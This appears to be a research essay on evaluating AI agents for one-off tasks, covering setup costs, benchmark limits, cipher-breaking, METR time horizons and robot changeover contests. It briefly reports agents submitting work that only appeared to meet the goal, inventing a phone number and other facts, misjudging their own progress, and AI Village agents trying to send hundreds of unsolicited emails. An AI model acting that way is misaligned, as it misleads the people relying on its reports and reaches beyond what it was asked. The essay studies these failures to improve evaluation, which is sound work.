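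CRUX has since tested agents on AI research. In an experiment published in July 2026, agents could do the engineering that research requires but struggled with other critical parts of the process. The same failures occurred with a second model and scaffold, which makes it less likely that they came from one badly configured agent.

### How much can a single case show?

A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but gives very little evidence of how often it would succeed. An agent that succeeds only one time in five could still succeed on a single run, and a reader who saw only that run couldn't tell it from a reliable agent. Repeating the task can also be expensive. Carlini's compiler cost about $20,000, so repeating the project a hundred times would cost about $2 million.

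The same problem makes it hard to compare agents. If one agent publishes its app and another doesn't, the difference may be due to luck or to changes in the environment over time. For example, Apple can alter its forms, and a later agent may find an earlier one's published solution online. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open-world evaluations are not useful for comparing the accuracy of different models.

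Human help also makes results harder to interpret. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked Claude Code and Codex to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and submitted solutions that only appeared to meet the goal. Claude Code succeeded when people guided it, but the published result doesn't show exactly how much of that success was due to the agent. The CRUX researchers therefore want evaluators to record every intervention.

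People can also disagree about what counts as success. Carlini's compiler could compile the Linux operating system, which has millions of lines of code, yet users complained that it failed on "hello world", the tiny program that beginners write first. The result was impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for a long time, but much less impressive as a product. A client with a one-off job usually wants something usable and has little interest in how long the agent kept working.

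Reading the logs closely can answer some of these questions, but it takes expertise and can miss things. The logs of a long task may run to hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than a person can read. In CRUX #1, the researchers were monitoring the agent and were unusually interested in its mistakes, but they did not notice the invented phone number until a later round of review. A small firm that gives an agent access to its accounts would probably watch it less closely, and an invented figure in its tax records could do more harm than a wrong phone number.

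## Could agents be better at one-off work than benchmarks suggest?

Robots and programmable machines were worthwhile mainly for repeated work, because each new job needed its own programming and often its own equipment. An agent built on a language model takes instructions in ordinary text, so switching it to a new job may take less work than with any earlier automation. If so, agents could save more labour on one-off work than on repeated work, much of which older machines and software already do.

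The hypothetical figures from the break-even example show how this could happen. A person needs 2 hours to prepare for a job and 3 hours per unit, while an older automated system needs 40 hours of setup and half an hour of attention per unit. Suppose an agent never fails and needs one hour of someone's time to give it instructions and access, plus an hour of checking per unit.

| Hours of human work | By hand | Older system | Agent |
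|---|---|---|---|
| One job, 50 units | 152 | 65 | 51 |
| 50 different jobs, one unit each | 250 | 2,025 | 100 |

On the repeated job, the agent saves only 14 hours compared with the older system. On the 50 different jobs, the older system is useless, and the agent saves 150 hours compared with working by hand. But that assumes setup takes only an hour per job, and if it takes four, the agent saves nothing on these jobs.

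### When every use of AI needed its own system

Until recently, AI had much the same problem as robots. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated which tasks American firms could profitably hand over to computer vision, software that interprets images. From a government database of occupations, they picked 420 tasks that the software might do, such as inspecting products for damage. They asked people familiar with the jobs how accurate a system would have to be, then compared the cost of building and running it for five years with the cost of the workers' time.

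One of the study's examples is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Bakers spend about 6 per cent of their time checking food quality, so a system that did this would save about $14,000 a year. The table shows the engineering costs in the main estimate and in a "bare-bones" version, where the data and computing are free and a small team can do the work. The last column is calculated from these costs with the study's discount rate of 5 per cent, counting only wages as savings.

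| Version | Upfront cost | Maintenance per year | Bakers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, before data and computing | $1,765,000 | $242,840 | 220 |
| Bare-bones | $165,000 | $122,840 | 56 |

Across the economy, firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that account for only 23 per cent of the pay for vision work. With the bare-bones costs, the share would be 49 per cent. If a single system could do each task for the whole country, it would be 88 per cent. The 88 per cent case uses the same technology as the 23 per cent case but spreads the upfront cost over far more work.

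The researchers took the engineering costs from a case study of a single project, which was not about vision, and applied them to every task. However, cutting these costs by four-fifths raised the 23 per cent to no more than 33 per cent. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* has since given a lower estimate of about 11 per cent for individual firms.

### What general-purpose models changed

The systems in these estimates started from a general model, and most of the expense came from adapting it to one task. Svanberg and colleagues recognised that costs would fall if a general model could do the task without further training, and noted that language models seemed to carry over to new contexts better than vision models. They still expected firms to need extra training for specialised knowledge, such as details of their own products.

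Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* predicted that automation would slow after an initial phase, because the remaining tasks would have to wait for new business models or large falls in cost. General-purpose AI models offer some of both. The developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers, so a customer with one small job no longer has to pay for a system to be built for it.

The firm using the agent still has to do its own share of the setup. In one of Svanberg and colleagues' case studies, a manufacturer wanted software to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. The researchers doubted that the makers of general models would ever have enough data on each firm's products. Today the manufacturer could give an agent its illustrated catalogue along with the photograph, which might make training unnecessary. But someone still has to make the catalogue,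 and if it is out of date, the agent may confidently identify the wrong part.

Easy setup also doesn't guarantee that using a model will save time. A baker could now photograph the flour and ask a model whether it has gone off, but looking at the flour would probably be quicker.

### How a benchmark can understate an agent

Benchmarks may miss some of this advantage. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate agents' abilities, but they also give reasons why benchmarks can understate them. Most of these reasons arise because benchmarks must run many tasks under the same conditions, which a client with a single job does not need to do.

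| Limit in the benchmark | Reason for it | What a client can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| A small budget per task | Hundreds of long runs would cost too much | Spend more on the one job |
| No human help | Nobody can supervise hundreds of runs | Answer a question or restart the agent |
| Failures caused by CAPTCHAs and similar obstacles | The test runs without anyone to clear them | Solve the puzzle by hand |
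| An average score | The aim is to measure typical performance | Try several times and keep the best result |

Suppose CAPTCHAs stop an agent on 20 of 100 web tasks, and it completes 70 per cent of the others. Its score is then 56 per cent. If a person took a few seconds to solve each CAPTCHA, the score might rise to 70 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is the better guide for a client who will be at the desk anyway, and the 56 per cent figure is better for one who wants to leave the agent working overnight.

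Larger budgets probably contributed to the rise in Remote Labor Index scores, although better models did too. An agent's average score across attempts is harder to dismiss, because making several attempts helps only if the client can recognise the good one. Kapoor and colleagues also report that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy.

Giving agents more freedom does not always make them look better, either. In the AI Village, which the group AI Digest has run since April 2025, several agents each have their own computer and share a chat. They receive open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or organising an event, and must work out most of the details themselves. In 2025 the agents kept inventing facts, misjudging their own progress and repeating steps that led nowhere, though agents from late in the year did notably better.

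The human times behind METR's horizons may cause another underestimate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded. If four people try a task, and two finish in 3 and 5 hours while the others give up after 8, the geometric mean of the successful times is 3.9 hours. An agent that completes the task gets credit for a 3.9-hour task, even though half of the people couldn't finish it in twice that time. This is why horizons rose when ErnestScribbler counted failed attempts. The correction makes agents look better at the tasks METR already uses, but those tasks are already specified.

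### Dozens of different ciphers

The best evidence that agents can switch to a new task with little setup comes from code-breaking. In autumn 2026, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Researchers were already developing specialised AI to break ciphers, but these solutions came after the release of the latest general models.

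One solver was Carter Church, an engineer who needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. He gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an encrypted 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, and the model broke the cipher in six hours. The source was a single blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). The model had to transcribe the symbols before it could decode them, and different specialists normally do these two tasks.

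The older approach made sense for a project at Notre-Dame in Paris, where historians trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 pages of medieval Latin records. Transcribing them by hand would have taken several decades. The system recognises between 88 and 94 per cent of the characters. Training it was worth the effort because it could be used on thousands of similar pages, but nobody would have trained a system just for the letter, which has only two dozen lines. Church said that historians had more important problems to solve, so many such ciphers were left unattended.

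Solving two messages encrypted with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, required still more preparation. Begeek's *Enigma : l’IA fait tomber deux messages historiques* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic did background research and reproduced the machine's workings to solve the messages, which had gone unsolved for years. Researching the machine and building a copy of it in software both count as setup, and the models did this work themselves.

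News stories usually report successes and leave out failures, so they are weak evidence of how often a method works. In this case, the successes can at least be compared with a list of unsolved ciphers that Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, maintains on the web. He said in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. This shows what agents can do at their best, but not how reliably they succeed, because nobody counted how many people had tried each cipher or how many times.

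Ciphers are also unusually convenient one-off jobs because the goal is obvious, a failed attempt does no damage, and the solver needs no passwords or decisions from a client. A correct solution usually reads as sensible text, so the agent can test its own ideas. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier similarly describes AI as good at work that involves a lot of searching and testing.

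Even here, somebody had to find the letter, and Church spent several evenings on it before asking Tomokiyo to verify the result. Checking can be harder when the message is short. Schneier's example was a 370-year-old cipher that Claude Fable 5.1 had reportedly solved in 44 minutes, but a reader soon posted a link to a refutation. The cipher has only two lines, which leaves little text for testing a proposed reading.

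### Work that nobody would have done

If agents make small jobs easy enough, people should begin doing jobs they used to skip. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* draws on a survey of 132 of the company's own engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27 per cent of their work with Claude would not have happened otherwise.

The 27 per cent figure is less precise than it looks, because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people to choose between five ranges, each 20 percentage points wide. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints, the average of people's true estimates could lie anywhere between 17 and 37 per cent. The respondents also work for the company that sells Claude, and they had to guess what they would have done without it. Some of the extra work counted in the figure may have been routine rather than one-off, such as tests that nobody had time to run.

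Still, the finding suggests a benefit that comparing working times would mismeasure. Suppose a chart would take an engineer three hours to make but is worth only one hour of the engineer's time, so nobody makes it. If an agent reduces the engineer's part to 20 minutes, the chart becomes worth making, and the gain is worth 40 minutes. Calculating the time saved would give 2 hours 40 minutes, and leaving out the chart because it replaced no existing work would give zero.

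These engineers know their own projects, so they can supply context from memory and quickly judge the result. Even so, most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Anthropic's economist McCrory says Claude tends to struggle most on the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable there. McCrory also says the value of a quick research overview depends on how well the user can evaluate it. A small firm that uses an agent because it lacks an expert may therefore gain less than Anthropic's engineers do.

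### Longer tasks and harder judgements

Agents have improved very quickly at run work. In their November 2026 update for METR, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models' 27-hour horizon was measured on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually did at least as well as the skilled people METR tested.

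The invented accounts job takes 20 hours, 14 of which are setup. Based on length alone, the best public model should succeed at it more often than not. But only some of the setup resembles METR's self-contained tasks: an agent can check whether two sets of figures agree, while the owner's decision about which records to keep is unlike those tasks.

METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article links such weaknesses to the difficulty of training models where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

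Designing an evaluation is a lot like specifying a one-off job, because somebody has to decide what is worth doing before anyone can do it. Feedback on such decisions is often slow; a firm that leaves the wrong records behind may not find out until its next tax return. These results are therefore more direct evidence about setup than the 27-hour horizon is. However, they come from only a few tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

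Agents can manage much longer projects when the specification is very good. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites Carlini's C compiler, a web browser and porting a large game to a new platform, projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra, who works at METR, estimates that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such projects in early 2026, when METR put the best model's horizon at about 12 hours. The results were imperfect. The browser, which hundreds of agents built in a week, could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary use.

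Cotra suggests that a very long project may be a collection of shorter ones. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide a project of any size among the others. But Cotra guesses that it might take two months to split a six-month project cleanly enough for workers with no view of the whole. In the setup model, an agent team turns a long job into many short pieces of run work by adding a large S at the beginning. Agents may be able to do much of this setup themselves, at least for software, because they can write far more plans and notes than people would.

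### Shorter horizons in real research

Figures from inside AI companies are less favorable than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

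Two months later, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the results varied by task, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failing 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The two reports are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks that take several days while failing many shorter ones.

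A success rate of 46 per cent on tasks of around three hours suggests a time horizon of roughly that length, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Missing background could explain some of the gap. METR's contractors took far longer than maintainers on the same fixes, so if OpenAI measured length by the time its own researchers would need, its three-hour tasks might take a newcomer much longer. Real requests may also be vague or impossible to fulfil. But the poor results on inference code suggest that difficult run work also contributes to the gap.

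*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even larger gap at a success rate of 80 per cent. Naam used benchmark scores to estimate that the best models had a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7-hour estimate is probably too high, since METR's own figure in November was 27 hours at a success rate of only 50 per cent, although on harder tasks. A lower estimate would reduce the ratios but would not change the internal horizons.

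A firm with a single job cannot make up for a failure with successes elsewhere, so a 12-minute horizon at 80 per cent success may matter more to the firm than a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent. OpenAI's researchers can presumably also reuse accounts, tools and instructions from one task to the next, while the firm starts without them.

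## How can an evaluation count the setup?

A firm with one job needs to know how likely an agent is to get through all of it, including the parts that benchmark makers usually do in advance. If the job consists of setup followed by run work, then:

P(success) = P(setup) × P(run work, given setup)

Suppose an agent gets the setup right on 60 per cent of jobs and then completes the run work on 90 per cent of those. It finishes 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 per cent of all jobs. On a benchmark that supplies the setup, the same agent scores 90 per cent. A client who relied on that score would expect 10 failures in 100 jobs but get 46.

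Testing the whole job directly is safer than multiplying scores from separate tests of setup and run work. Multiplying can underestimate an agent's success rate, because the jobs it can set up are probably easier than the rest. Suppose an agent finishes 90 of 100 fully prepared jobs. Starting from nothing, it sets up the 60 easiest and finishes 57 of them. Its real success rate is 57 per cent, but multiplying 60 per cent by 90 per cent gives 54 per cent. Multiplying can also overestimate success, because an agent's own setup may contain a fault that its checks miss, and the run work then fails more often than it would in an environment prepared by experts.

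### Four designs

Evaluators already log human preparation and use cold starts, which begin before anyone has done any setup for the agent. Graded context and mixed runs are proposals, though each extends something researchers or factories have tried.

| Design | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Success on the whole job | Existing method, used in part by installation tests such as DeployBench |
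| Graded context: the same task with more or less information supplied | How much each piece of preparation helps | Proposal, extending GDPval's test with shorter prompts |
| Mixed run: a series of unlike tasks | The cost of each changeover | Proposal, based on how factories time changeovers |
| Preparation log | The hours and money people spend on setup | Existing method, used in CRUX #1 |

For the accounts job, a cold start would give the agent only the owner's first request and someone who can answer questions and grant access. That person can easily distort the result by volunteering a list of renamed accounts, which does part of the setup for the agent, or by taking two days to send a password, which may make a good agent miss its deadline. Evaluators could give the person a fixed list of facts to reveal only when the agent asks, and set a fixed delay before each answer.

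A cold start also doesn't show where a failed job went wrong. If evaluators check the setup before the run work begins, they can measure both factors in the formula. Kuang and colleagues considered a finer breakdown, splitting real installation instructions into steps and checking each one, but this needed so much manual labelling that they planted known errors instead.

Graded context shows which preparation is worth doing. Suppose a client saves 10 hours if the agent succeeds, but has to do the whole job by hand if it fails. The figures in this table are invented. The last column is the success rate times 10 hours, minus the preparation time.

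| Supplied to the agent | Human preparation | Success rate | Average hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 0 hours | 40% | 4 |
| The request and the right files | 1 hour | 60% | 5 |
| The same, with a detailed brief | 3 hours | 75% | 4.5 |
| The same, with a configured computer | 5 hours | 90% | 4 |

A typical benchmark would report only the 90 per cent, but this client does best by supplying only the files. The design can mislead if the extra information gives away part of the answer. Comparing agents with people under this design also requires many human participants, because a person who has tried a task at one level knows too much to try it at another.

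A mixed run measures what Upton called mobility. In the setup model, m similar jobs take S + mv hours, while m unlike jobs with the same amount of run work take mS + mv. Dividing the difference, (m − 1)S, by m − 1 gives the average changeover time. If ten similar jobs take 7 hours and ten unlike ones take 16, each of the nine changeovers takes an hour on average.

This calculation goes wrong if the unlike jobs are also harder. Evaluators should vary the order of the jobs, since an agent may carry over useful notes from one job or be hindered by files left from another. Elapsed time matters less for agents than for factories, because a company can start ten copies of an agent and do all ten jobs at once. Somebody still has to brief each copy, so human time per changeover is usually the more useful figure.

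A preparation log records the time and money spent on what the designers supplied. In CRUX #1, that was about eight person-hours and $50. Somebody also checked on the agent once a day, and if each check took six minutes, ten days of checks would add another hour. Logs can easily omit small tasks like this, as well as work that other people did years earlier. The hours logged also depend on who does the preparation, since an expert may need one hour for a task that takes the client's staff five. A useful log records who did each task and whether the result can be reused on the next job, so that a reader can work out S for a different n.

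### Robot contests with surprise products

The best precedents for timing changeovers come from robotics. The World Robot Summit, a contest and exhibition organised by the Japanese government, held an assembly challenge in 2018 and 2021 under the slogan "Toward agile one-off manufacturing". *World robot summit 2020 assembly challenge* (Yokokohji, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) describes the organisers' five levels of production system. Level 1, where many existing robots were, has no expected changeover. Levels 2 to 5 allow a month, a week, two days and less than a day for a changeover. The organisers considered a month possible with current technology and made two days the contest's target.

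Teams had to build robots that could assemble a belt drive, a small unit with a motor, two pulleys and a belt. *Robots Assembling Machines* (von Drigalski, Schlette and colleagues, 2019) reports that untrained people took 6 to 8 minutes to assemble one and about 4 minutes after some practice. One round in 2018 added a second unit with unfamiliar parts. Teams received the specifications the day before and the parts two hours before. They could choose among four levels of difficulty, and at the hardest, a chain and sprockets replaced the belt and pulleys.

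Only one of the 16 teams, FA.COM, assembled even the normal unit. It took 50 minutes and seven restarts in the surprise round, then less than 20 minutes at an exhibition the next day. Yet teams scored more points in the surprise round than in the ordinary assembly round. Von Drigalski and colleagues explain that the surprise round also included the normal unit, which teams had already practised, so the points may not have come from the unfamiliar parts. A run that mixes new and familiar work therefore needs a separate score for each.

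The two hours with the new parts were also a tiny fraction of the total setup. FA.COM estimated that it had spent 6 person-months on its system, while the winner, SDU Robotics, estimated 80. The eight teams that broke down their effort by task reported spending an average of 5 per cent of it on the surprise round, and three of them reported none.

The organisers later judged the 2018 surprise somewhat unrealistic, because a team cannot build a robot hand for a part it knows nothing about. In 2021 they kept the same parts but reversed the layout, and told teams two days ahead. Teams could also choose a harder version with some different parts, for which they learned the range of possible parts a month ahead and the exact parts the day before.

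Seven teams competed on site. One completed a normal unit, and none completed a surprise unit. The winner, ROBO-SUPPO plus, earned 225 of 650 points, or 35 per cent. On the surprise units, all six attempts to attach the motor to its plate failed. The reversed layout was an apparently small change, but one team found it harder because its setup, with two robot arms placed asymmetrically, depended on the normal layout.

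Some steps were difficult for people too. *Lessons Learned Developing an Assembly System for WRS 2020 Assembly Challenge* (Naik, Parashar and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team failed eight times out of ten when inserting a tight-fitting shaft by hand. A low robot score on that step would not by itself show that robots were worse than people.

The ranking did not reliably show which robots could switch jobs by themselves. ROBO-SUPPO plus had to change almost all its programs for the surprise product. The third-placed team, O2AC, had software that could plan the robots' movements from digital drawings, but its best score on the surprise day was 6 points, compared with 74 for the winner. The winner had also completed its normal unit that day, which presumably earned many of those points. Yokokohji and colleagues note that two days gave people enough time to reprogram ordinary industrial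 robots, and that same-day disclosure would have made this difficult. Likewise, an evaluation that gives two days' notice measures an AI agent together with its developers.

Other contests give teams different amounts of notice. In the manufacturing part of the Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Competition, teams get design data weeks ahead and revised data when the competition starts, according to *Research Challenges and Progress in Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Competitions* (Sun, Falco and colleagues, 2021). In the 2025 contest described in automatica's *Robothon®*, teams received a new task board and had about five weeks from the kick-off meeting to submit their results.

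The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests robots' agility in a simulated factory. In *Autonomous Robot Task Execution in Flexible Manufacturing*, a paper on the 2023 contest, agility includes recovering from failures, needing less setup for new products, coping with parts in different positions, and swapping one robot for another with little reprogramming. NIST's *ARIAC Results* reports that the 2017 teams faced failing grippers, faulty parts and urgent orders over 15 trials, with scores for performance, efficiency and cost. The published standings combine these scores into one ranking. A robot can do well by recovering from a dropped part even if it is slow to learn a new job, so readers can't tell from the ranking which team adapted fastest to a new product.

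### Charging for preparation

The 2025 World Robot Summit had a packing task in which robots put bottles into cartons and cartons into cases. World Robot Summit's *Manufacturing Robotics Challenge Rules and Regulations for WRS 2025* (2025) set one prize for completing a full order of normal products on the first try and another for doing so with surprise products. According to World Robot Summit's *Closing & Competition Results Flash Report*, Team SIS @ PISCO won the prize for normal products and nobody won the prize for surprise products, which under the published rules means that no team completed the surprise order on its first try.

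The contest also charged teams for preparation. Each team had to submit a table of costs, including the number of people who built the system multiplied by their hours, and assessors checked it at the venue. The final score was:

points − cost of operating staff − cost of development above 30 million yen

In the rules' worked example, a team earns 2,400 points. It loses 2,666 because one worker attends the system for 20 minutes, and another 444 because the system cost 5 million yen more than the threshold. The final score is −710.

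Development counts for so little because the rules spread it over 900,000 minutes of expected use, or three years. Each 20-minute try carries 1/45,000 of the excess. That is reasonable for a robot arm that will pack thousands of orders, but the same rule would hide nearly all the development behind a tool built for one surprise product and then thrown away. A log for one-off tasks should count preparation in full against a job if no other job can use it, and spread only the preparation that later jobs can share.

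### How many one-off tasks are enough?

Suppose evaluators draw N tasks at random from the jobs they care about, and an agent attempts each one once and succeeds on a share p. The standard error, which is the typical distance between this share and the agent's success rate on all such jobs, is:

√(p(1 − p)/N)

With 50 tasks and a success rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is 7 percentage points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 14 points in each direction. That is too wide to rank an agent at 50 per cent against another at 58, and halving the error takes four times as many tasks. But 50 tasks are enough to show that an agent scoring 54 per cent from a cold start does far worse than the 90 per cent it gets on prepared tasks.

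Repeating the same tasks reduces the standard error much less than adding new ones. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on half of the tasks and a 20 per cent chance on the other half. With N tasks and k attempts per task, the standard error of its average success rate is √(0.09/N + 0.16/(Nk)), where 0.09 is the variance between tasks and 0.16 is the variance between attempts at the same task.

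| Test | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one attempt each | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 tasks, eight attempts each | 400 | 4.7 points |
| 50 tasks, unlimited attempts | Unlimited | 4.2 points |
| 400 tasks, one attempt each | 400 | 2.5 points |

Repeating the tasks averages out luck in individual attempts, but the result still depends on which 50 tasks were chosen. Variations on the same task can also add less information than unrelated tasks. Kuang and colleagues made 4,201 installation tasks from 323 projects, or about 13 per project. If results within a project had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the 4,201 tasks would give about as much information on the average success rate as 913 unrelated ones.

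Measuring reliability on a given job still requires repeated attempts. In the finals of a contest for remotely controlled robots, four teams completed the whole course at least once, but only two did so on both runs. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024) raises the concern that teams had only two runs, on a course they had first experienced the day before, and that a single failure ended a run. A ranking based on one run could easily have been different.

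No formula corrects for a biased choice of tasks. If evaluators include only jobs with public files and cooperative clients, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate for those jobs but still leaves the others untested.

### What evaluators should report

Kapoor and colleagues recommend several practices for reporting open-world evaluations, and most of them suit any test that includes setup. Evaluators should state what they are measuring and what a result would imply. For the accounts job, a result may show that the agent moved the records without showing that the owner could file a tax return from the new books.

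Evaluators should also design the task so that people can easily step in, and record when, why and how they do. Without that record, a reader cannot tell whether the agent worked out which accounts to move or was told.

Evaluators should analyse the agent's logs as well as the outcome. Kapoor and colleagues suggest looking at how the agent divided up the problem, where it got stuck, how it recovered and whether it misrepresented its progress. Evaluators should also publish the logs so that outside researchers can check the analysis and look for things it missed. Logs from a real firm's accounts would contain bank details, so evaluators would have to remove those details or use an invented firm.

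The researchers also suggest live monitoring, perhaps by a second agent, because reading logs afterwards can be too late. In the AI Village, for example, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. The researchers also advise evaluators to report costs and, where partial progress is measurable, to find out whether a larger budget would help.

Another recommendation is to do dry runs. A client with one job may have no chance to practise, so the preparation log should include the hours and money spent on dry runs.

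### Cost, fairness and training

Tests that include setup can take a lot of evaluators' time. If each of 50 cold starts took an evaluator eight hours, the whole test would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Evaluators could save time by running every agent on a large set of prepared tasks and giving it a cold start on a random sample of similar ones. Benchmark makers have to work out the setup for their own tasks anyway, so recording how long it takes would add very little work.

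A more serious problem is that a cold start in the real world is hard to reproduce, because it gives up the frozen environment that Zhu and colleagues recommend. But much of the setup does not need a live environment. Evaluators can freeze a bare computer, a disorganised folder of files and a client's scripted answers, and still leave the agent to do the configuring, searching and asking. In the 2021 assembly challenge, referees similarly used templates to lay out the parts in the same positions for every team in a round, but teams did not know the layout in advance. For work that needs a live service, evaluators can test the agents in the same week and publish the date.

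Comparing two agents may be unfair if one comes with a browser and connections to accounting software and the other has only a command line. Giving both the same scaffold helps a developer compare the models, but a client is buying the whole system and needs to compare the agents with their own tools. An evaluation could report both comparisons and count each system's preparation against it.

Those charges need standard prices. In 2018, some robot teams left borrowed robots out of their cost estimates, which made their systems look cheaper than the others. The 2025 rules set a fixed price per robot axis (a joint or direction of movement), regardless of what a team had paid. For agents, evaluators could use list prices for models and one hourly rate for human preparation.

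The risk that a published test becomes training material is harder to remove, especially if evaluators also publish the logs. Sun and colleagues observe that teams in contests with fixed tasks usually over-engineer their solutions or work around the rules. At one early grasping contest, the winning team attached foam cubes to every object so its robot could hold the objects.

Evaluators can announce the kind of surprise in advance and keep the details secret, as the robot contests do. They can use new tasks in each round and publish each task's logs only after retiring it. Training on retired tasks is not necessarily a problem, because an agent that learns from them to ask better questions or check its installations has become more useful. If it has only memorised the solutions, its score should fall in the next round.
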